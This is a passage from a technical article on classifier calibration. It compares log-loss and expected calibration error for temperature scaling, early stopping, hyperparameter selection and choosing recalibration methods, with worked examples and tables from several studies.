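Fitting a temperature by log-loss needs relatively little data because it estimates only one number. By Wang's estimate, temperature scaling is about 20 times more data-efficient than estimating ECE. The error left by fitting a temperature to n examples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the error in estimating ECE shrinks more slowly, in proportion to (Lε/n)^(1/3) by Wang's cube-root law, where L is the slope limit and ε the error rate.

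The figure of 20 doesn't follow from these formulas. For n = 10,000 and Lε = 0.05:

1. The first expression is 1/√10,000 = 0.010.
2. The second is (0.05/10,000)^(1/3) = 0.017.
3. Their ratio is 0.58, not 0.05 as Wang states.
4. Fitting a temperature would reach an error of 0.017 with about 3,400 examples, roughly a third of 10,000.

The formulas therefore imply that about a third as much data is needed. A ratio of 0.05 would mean 1/400 as much data, not 1/20, because the error shrinks with 1/√n.

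Both formulas also omit constants, so the factor of three isn't reliable either. A classifier whose confidences are all near 0.9 after scaling gives a more concrete comparison. Fitting its temperature on n examples leaves an average calibration error of about 0.24/√n, which is 0.009 with 650 examples. A perfectly calibrated classifier has an expected ECE of 0.009 from chance alone when it is measured with 15 bins on 10,000 examples. That is about 15 times as many examples, so Wang's figure may be of the right order in some cases despite the faulty calculation.

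However, Wang assumes that one temperature can calibrate the model completely. In the example with two margins, a single temperature leaves a calibration error of at least 0.047, however much data is used. Wang also compares fitting a temperature with estimating the value of ECE. Choosing a temperature by ECE is a different task, because it requires only finding the temperature with the lowest ECE. Every temperature is tested on the same validation examples, so the ECE estimates share much of their chance error. If a two-class model gave every prediction the same margin and was right more than half the time, both objectives would set the confidence equal to the observed accuracy and so choose the same temperature.

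Choosing the temperature by ECE is riskier mainly because ECE can have several minima. Suppose the validation set contains 250 examples from each group in the two-margin example. The temperature chosen by log-loss then has a standard deviation of about 0.20 between samples. The temperature chosen by ECE usually falls near the minimum at 2.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.24. But in roughly one sample in ten, the other minimum happens to be lower, and minimizing ECE gives a temperature near 1, which leaves the network almost as overconfident as before. Such a large error should be less common in a real network, where margins are more varied, but plotting ECE against T is an easy way to check for it.

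Luo and colleagues' main experiments offer some further evidence about noise. They divided the validation images among simulated data sources, which stood for organisations such as hospitals that can't reveal individual records. Each source added random noise to the statistics it shared. The median ECEs were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest log-loss | 0.116 | 0.158 | 0.060 |
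| Lowest ECE | 0.116 | 0.166 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy matching | 0.084 | 0.089 | 0.029 |

With this noise, ECE no longer did better than log-loss, and accuracy matching was clearly the best. ECE uses a separate noisy statistic for each of its 15 bins and takes absolute values, so the noise can't cancel across bins. Accuracy matching uses only one noisy statistic, the difference between total confidence and the number of correct predictions. The result is only a rough guide to ordinary validation sets, because the privacy rules required different amounts of noise for different methods.

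### Practice in 2026

Log-loss remains the usual choice. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) describe it as customary, and scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, uses it for temperature scaling. Mattei and Loureiro also point out that, with enough data, minimizing log-loss finds the temperature that brings the network's probabilities closest to the true ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, even if no temperature calibrates the network.

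*Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R, 2026) reports the best temperature by ECE and the best by log-loss for four versions of Laya, the model that picks from a list of options. On questions with 12 options, the released version had an average confidence of 0.947 but an accuracy of only 0.722. A badly chosen temperature caused part of this overconfidence. The configuration file set the temperature to 0.1006 for questions with 11 or more options. The software raised this to its minimum of 0.5, which still doubled the logits of an already overconfident model.

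For each version, they multiplied the temperature in use by a range of factors and computed ECE with ten equal-width bins:

| Version of Laya | Best factor by ECE | Best factor by log-loss | ECE before | Lowest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 4.32 | 4.04 | 0.225 | 0.046 |
| Released, for typed decisions | 1.97 | 1.73 | 0.152 | 0.050 |
| Fine-tuned on support tickets | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
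| Also fine-tuned on staff requests | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.030 | 0.016 |

For the released version, the two factors correspond to temperatures of 2.16 and 2.02. They differ by about 7%, which is probably less than the uncertainty in either. In the two-margin example, a temperature fitted by log-loss to 270 examples, the number of questions here, would typically be off by about 13%. The temperatures differed more for the second version, but ECE again gave the higher one, as in most of Komisarenko and Kull's results.

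Khan and colleagues chose the factors and measured ECE on the same 270 questions, so the lowest ECEs are lower than should be expected on new questions, as they acknowledge. They also estimate that a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.024 on this many questions. The fine-tuned versions' ECEs are too close to that level to show whether a different temperature would help. For the released version, either ECE or log-loss would have shown that the temperature was about four times too low.

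## Choosing hyperparameters and stopping points

A temperature changes only how confident a classifier is. Most other hyperparameters also change which classes it predicts and how well its probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. Examples are the length of training, the loss function and the strength of regularisation, a penalty that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Refinement loss then varies between the candidates, so the best argument for choosing a temperature by ECE doesn't apply to these hyperparameters.

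### Stopping when ECE is lowest

Networks train in epochs, or passes through the training set. Researchers can save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, after each epoch. Early stopping means using the checkpoint that scores best on the validation set instead of the last one.

Mukhoti and colleagues tried this with 50-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, one trained by log-loss and one by a version of focal loss. They trained both for 350 epochs and chose checkpoints by three validation measures. The test results, without temperature scaling, were:

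| Checkpoint | Log-loss training: epoch | Error | ECE | Focal loss training: epoch | Error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation ECE | 151 | 7.34% | 1.69% | 257 | 5.52% | 0.85% |
| Lowest validation log-loss | 153 | 6.69% | 2.28% | 266 | 5.34% | 1.33% |
| Lowest validation error | 344 | 5.00% | 4.46% | 343 | 4.99% | 1.43% |
| Last epoch | 350 | 4.95% | 4.35% | 350 | 4.98% | 1.55% |

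For the network trained by log-loss, stopping by ECE reduced test ECE from 4.35% to 1.69%. But it also raised the number of mistakes on the 10,000 test images from 495 to 734, an increase far too large to be due to chance in the choice of test images. With focal loss, stopping by ECE added 54 mistakes. Mukhoti and colleagues report only one network of each kind, so the exact numbers could differ in another run.

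Stopping early was also unnecessary for good calibration. Komisarenko and Kull obtained an ECE of 1.03% by applying temperature scaling to the same type of network, trained by log-loss to the last epoch of the same schedule, with an error rate of 5.0%. Temperature scaling could therefore match the calibration achieved by early stopping without the 239 additional mistakes.

### Regularisation and the loss function

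Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, penalise a network for giving different probabilities to inputs that it represents similarly. The penalty is smallest when neighbouring predictions agree, whether or not they are right. If it is too strong, it makes predictions less informative, which can lower ECE while harming accuracy and log-loss. Horowitz and Gal therefore used validation log-loss to choose the strength of the penalty, the epoch at which it starts and the final checkpoint.

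Horowitz and Gal also tested selecting by ECE instead of log-loss. Across eleven combinations of data and network, this lowered test ECE by an average of 0.85 percentage points and raised log-loss by 0.017. For a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 3.95% to 2.47%, but log-loss rose from 0.803 to 0.871. Here too, recalibration could have reduced ECE more. The best of five methods reduced the ECE of the networks selected by log-loss to 1.11%, although this figure is somewhat optimistic because they identified the best method from the test results.

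In another of their comparisons, on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network, keeping the penalty constant to the end of training gave an ECE of 1.55% and an accuracy of 93.6%. Gradually reducing it worsened ECE to 2.29% but raised accuracy to 94.3% and lowered log-loss. In the other three CIFAR comparisons, however, reducing the penalty improved both ECE and log-loss.

The choice of loss function can produce the same conflict, even after temperature scaling. Focal loss multiplies the log-loss of each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability given to the true class, so a larger γ takes it further from ordinary log-loss. Komisarenko and Kull's results for CIFAR-10 were:

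| Training loss | Accuracy | Log-loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 95.0% | 0.16 | 1.03% |
| Focal loss, γ = 1 | 95.0% | 0.17 | 1.05% |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 94.3% | 0.19 | 1.48% |
| Focal loss, γ = 7 | 93.1% | 0.23 | 0.66% |

They fitted the temperature by log-loss for the log-loss column and by ECE for the ECE column. Someone choosing by ECE would pick the network with γ = 7, which makes 190 more mistakes per 10,000 images than the network trained by log-loss and has a log-loss more than 40% higher. With 15 equal-mass bins and 10,000 images, a perfectly calibrated classifier of this accuracy could have an ECE of up to about 0.8% by chance alone. The network with γ = 7 may therefore be almost perfectly calibrated, but it is the worst of the four for most purposes.

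On the other two data sets, ECE and log-loss selected the same one of these four losses, γ = 3 for CIFAR-100 and γ = 7 for Tiny ImageNet. So ECE can lead to a good choice when the better-calibrated model is also the more informative one, but a lower ECE doesn't ensure that a model is more informative.

### Why log-loss can stop training too early

In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiment, choosing the stopping epoch by validation log-loss worked almost as badly as choosing it by ECE. Validation log-loss was lowest at epoch 153, when the error rate was 6.69%, but further training would have reduced the error rate to 4.95%.

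Guo and colleagues had also found in 2017 that log-loss on new data began to rise while accuracy was still improving. Mukhoti and colleagues traced how this happens. Late in training, a network can keep lowering its training log-loss by enlarging its weights, which raises its confidence. On the test images, the log-loss of correctly classified examples kept falling, while that of misclassified examples rose sharply because the network became increasingly confident in its mistakes. This rise accounted for the whole increase in the average.

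Suppose a network for a two-class problem gives all its predictions the same confidence, which grows during training:

| | Epoch 50 | Epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 86% |
| Confidence | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.12 |
| Log-loss | 0.500 | 0.565 |
| Log-loss after temperature scaling | 0.500 | 0.405 |

ECE and log-loss are both lower at epoch 50. But a temperature of about 2.14 would reduce the later network's confidence from 0.98 to 0.86, and its probabilities would then be much better than those from epoch 50. Log-loss rises between the two epochs only because calibration loss, which a temperature can remove, rises by more than refinement loss falls. Recalibration could not have produced that fall in refinement loss.

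The effect can be as large in real networks. Mukhoti and colleagues report that temperature scaling cut the log-loss of a fully trained 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 by about half, from 0.412 to 0.204.

### Refine, then calibrate

In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues propose selecting by refinement loss and dealing with calibration afterwards. They estimate refinement loss by recalibrating the network on the validation set and measuring what loss is left:

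estimated refinement loss = min over g in G of (1/n) Σ loss(g(p_i), y_i)

Here p_i is the list of probabilities for validation example i, y_i is its true class, and G is the set of recalibration functions under consideration. If G contained every possible function, g could simply memorise the validation labels, and the estimate would usually be zero. For neural networks, Berta and colleagues therefore use temperature scaling, which has only one parameter:

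1. After each epoch, compute the network's probabilities on the validation set.
2. Find the temperature with the lowest log-loss.
3. Record the log-loss at that temperature.
4. After training, keep the checkpoint with the lowest recorded value and apply a fitted temperature to it.

The same steps can select any other hyperparameter, with one temperature fit for each candidate. Fitting the temperature and measuring the loss on the same validation examples normally makes the loss look too low. But cross-validation worked no better, probably because one parameter can't fit much noise.

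If no temperature calibrates the network completely, the estimate of refinement loss is too high because it includes the remaining calibration loss. This hardly matters if the model will be temperature-scaled anyway, because the recorded value then estimates the loss of the model people will use, which is what the selection should minimise.

#### The theory for logistic regression

Berta and colleagues show that calibration and refinement can favour different settings even in a very simple problem. Two classes are equally common, and the inputs in each follow a normal distribution, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. A linear classifier multiplies the input by a weight vector w and converts the result to a probability. The best possible weights are w* = 2Σ⁻¹μ. Two numbers describe how any other w performs:

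confidence level = √(wᵀΣw)

expertise level = wᵀΣw* / √(wᵀΣw)

The expertise level depends only on the direction of w. It determines the refinement loss and the error rate, which is Φ(−expertise/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The confidence level also depends on the length of w. The calibration loss is zero when the two levels are equal. With an expertise level of 2, for example, the error rate is 16%. If the confidence level is 4, the classifier is overconfident, and a temperature of 4/2 = 2 calibrates it perfectly.

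Regularised logistic regression chooses w by minimising the training log-loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Changing λ changes both the direction and the length of w, and the λ that gives the best direction may not give the right length. The λ with the lowest validation log-loss is a compromise between the two.

To calculate the size of the effect, Berta and colleagues let the numbers of features and examples grow in a fixed ratio. With half as many features as examples and a best possible error rate of 10%, selecting λ by refinement loss and then recalibrating lowered log-loss by 2%. Simulations with 2,000 examples closely matched the theory. The reduction reached 25% in other versions of the problem.

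The theory also predicts that choosing the stopping point by log-loss can end training too early or too late. When most features are about equally informative, calibration loss tends to reach its minimum before refinement loss, as it does in image networks, and training stops too early. When only a few features are informative, refinement loss tends to reach its minimum first, and training stops too late. The result that one temperature calibrates the classifier perfectly depends on the assumed normal distributions, so it holds only approximately for real networks.

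#### Measured gains

For image networks, Berta and colleagues trained two architectures ten times each on three data sets, including SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They applied temperature scaling to every selected checkpoint, so the results differ only in how they selected it. The table gives the average test log-loss, with accuracy in brackets:

| Data set and network | Selected by log-loss | Selected by log-loss after scaling |
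|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.161 (94.6%) | 0.154 (95.1%) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.123 (95.9%) | 0.120 (96.3%) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.015 (73.2%) | 0.983 (73.0%) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.798 (78.4%) | 0.771 (78.5%) |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.120 (96.9%) | 0.119 (97.0%) |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 0.109 (97.3%) | 0.109 (97.3%) |

On CIFAR-100, log-loss fell by about 3%, well beyond the variation between runs, and ECE fell from about 2.0% to 1.6%. The reductions on CIFAR-10 are less certain, and there were practically none on SVHN. Selecting by accuracy is simpler and did nearly as well on CIFAR-10, but it gave the highest log-loss on SVHN. Selecting by raw log-loss lowered accuracy by at most half a point in these experiments, compared with 1.7 points in Mukhoti and colleagues' single run. The learning-rate schedule and regularisation strength affect how overconfident a network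 becomes during training, so the advantage of the method will vary between training recipes.

Berta and colleagues also used the method to choose the stopping point and the best of 30 random hyperparameter settings for three types of model on 196 tabular data sets. It helped on most of the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 examples, whose validation sets had at least 1,600. On smaller data sets, the results were too noisy to show a clear benefit. With only a few hundred validation examples, there is little reason to prefer the method to ordinary log-loss.

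### Comparing models at their best temperatures

In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) had already recommended comparing finished models by log-loss at the best temperature. They argue that log-loss at unsuitable temperatures can rank methods almost arbitrarily. In one of their ImageNet experiments, averaging an ensemble's predictions over several altered copies of each image made log-loss worse before temperature scaling but better after it. Berta and colleagues use the same score to choose checkpoints and hyperparameters. According to their theory, this works because the score estimates refinement loss.

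Mukhoti and colleagues' tables show an even clearer reversal between ordinary training and label smoothing, which trains a network towards a probability slightly below 1 for the true class. For a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, label smoothing had the lower log-loss before temperature scaling, 0.277 against 0.412. After scaling, ordinary training had the lower log-loss, 0.204 against 0.277. The order reversed in the same way for all four networks they tested on CIFAR-10 and all four on CIFAR-100, so anyone who chose by raw log-loss and fitted a temperature later would have ended up with the method with the higher final log-loss every time.

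Ashukha and colleagues reject ECE for ranking models, partly because its bias differs from one model to another. They also argue, mistakenly, that an infinite temperature minimises ECE; an accurate network has a very large ECE at extreme temperatures.

Many benchmarks have no separate validation set, and a model that gives up some training data to create one can't be fairly compared with models trained on all of it. Ashukha and colleagues instead split the test set randomly into halves, fit the temperature on each half and measure log-loss on the other. They repeat this five times and average the results. This allows a fair comparison of finished models, but choosing hyperparameters the same way would leave no unseen data for the final evaluation.

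Log-loss at the best temperature is the wrong criterion if nobody will recalibrate the model, or if the fitted temperature won't suit the data the model is used on. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) argues that a temperature fitted to a language model on one data set generalises poorly to others. Its method chooses the temperature and the model's weights together by log-loss, requiring the weights to minimise the training loss at that temperature. Raw log-loss on data like those in the intended use is a better criterion for comparing models that will be used as they are, because their overconfidence will affect real decisions.

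Raw log-loss is still used to select checkpoints. Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, describe a family of language models that give probabilities for a fixed list of answers. They chose checkpoints by log-loss on 1,200 validation examples, explicitly not by ECE or test accuracy, and then fitted a temperature on 1,993 others. The temperatures for their three decision-only models were 1.11, 1.07 and 1.02. Scaling by temperatures this close to 1 changes the models very little, so selecting by log-loss after scaling would probably have made little difference. They trained for only one epoch, which gives a model less opportunity to become overconfident from seeing the same examples repeatedly.

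### Choosing a recalibration method

Recalibration happens after training, but the choice of method can affect more than calibration. Methods such as histogram binning discard information and can change the predicted class.

Roelofs and colleagues compared ways of choosing the best of three recalibration methods for each of ten networks. They took the best method to be the one with the smallest calibration error according to curves fitted to the network's outputs. Choosing by ordinary ECE gave that method for only three networks, while choosing by the monotonic sweep gave it for seven. They fitted a beta distribution to the confidences and, for accuracy, used the best of several simple curves, judged by a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters.

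Picking one of three methods at random would match the reference for 3.3 networks on average, so ordinary ECE, with three matches, did no better than chance in this test. The sweep matched the reference for the same three networks and four others. If neither were better, all four of the networks where they differed would favour the same one about one time in eight, so the evidence that the sweep is better is weaker than seven matches against three suggests.

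The reference may also favour the sweep, because the reference's accuracy curves all rise with confidence, as the sweep assumes. It may be inaccurate for histogram binning and isotonic regression, because these methods produce a limited number of distinct confidences, which a smooth distribution describes poorly.

Calibration error, even when estimated perfectly, doesn't measure how much information a method discards, so a proper score on held-out data is a better guide. Berta and colleagues keep isotonic regression's log-loss finite by mixing its predictions with a uniform distribution, which gets a weight of 1/(n + 1) for n calibration examples. With this correction, isotonic regression still had a considerably higher log-loss than temperature scaling on their tabular data.

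### Minimising ECE within a limit

A compromise would be to choose the model with the lowest ECE among those whose accuracy or log-loss is within a set limit of the best. In Mukhoti and colleagues' results for log-loss training, the selected epoch depends on that limit. If the error rate may be at most 1 percentage point above the lowest, the rule selects the last epoch, with an ECE of 4.35%. A limit of 2 points selects epoch 153, and a limit of 2.5 points selects epoch 151. Someone has to set the limit in advance by deciding how many extra mistakes a given improvement in calibration is worth.

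One way to avoid setting a limit is to discard only the models that are clearly inferior. Horowitz and Gal call a method Pareto-optimal if no other method is at least as good on both accuracy and ECE and better on one of them. Their own method passed this test in five of eight settings, both before and after temperature scaling. But several models can pass, and the test gives no way to choose among them. The result can also depend on tiny differences. Among Mukhoti and colleagues' eight checkpoints, the one from the last epoch of log-loss training had an ECE of 4.35%, compared with 1.55% for the one from the last epoch of focal loss training. The log-loss checkpoint still passes because it made three fewer mistakes on 10,000 images than the focal loss checkpoint.

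A limit on accuracy also doesn't prevent a loss of information. Chidambaram and Ge's trick of giving every prediction the same confidence leaves accuracy unchanged and brings ECE close to zero, so selecting by ECE would favor it under any accuracy limit. A limit on log-loss would exclude it. In Horowitz and Gal's CIFAR-100 example, selecting by ECE raised log-loss by 8.5%, so a 1% limit on the increase would have ruled out that choice too. If the final model will have a fitted temperature, the limit should apply to log-loss after temperature scaling. Otherwise, the limit could exclude an informative network only for being overconfident.

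Any such rule also needs enough validation data to measure both quantities. An error rate of 5% measured on 500 examples has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a limit of half a point would often exclude models by chance. The lowest ECE among many candidates is likely to be low partly by luck. Suppose 30 models are perfectly calibrated, with confidences near 0.9, and the sampling errors in their measurements are independent. With 5,000 validation examples and 15 bins, their average measured ECE would be about 0.013, but the lowest would be about 0.008. Models tested on the same examples share some of their sampling error, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

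The opposite rule, which selects the model with the lowest log-loss among those with an acceptable ECE, makes more sense for a company or hospital that has to meet a fixed limit on ECE. The limit must be well above the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance, or good models will fail it. After temperature scaling, the limit may rarely change which model is selected. For the image networks that Berta and colleagues selected by log-loss after scaling, all six average ECEs were between 0.6% and 1.6%, so they would have met a limit of 2%.
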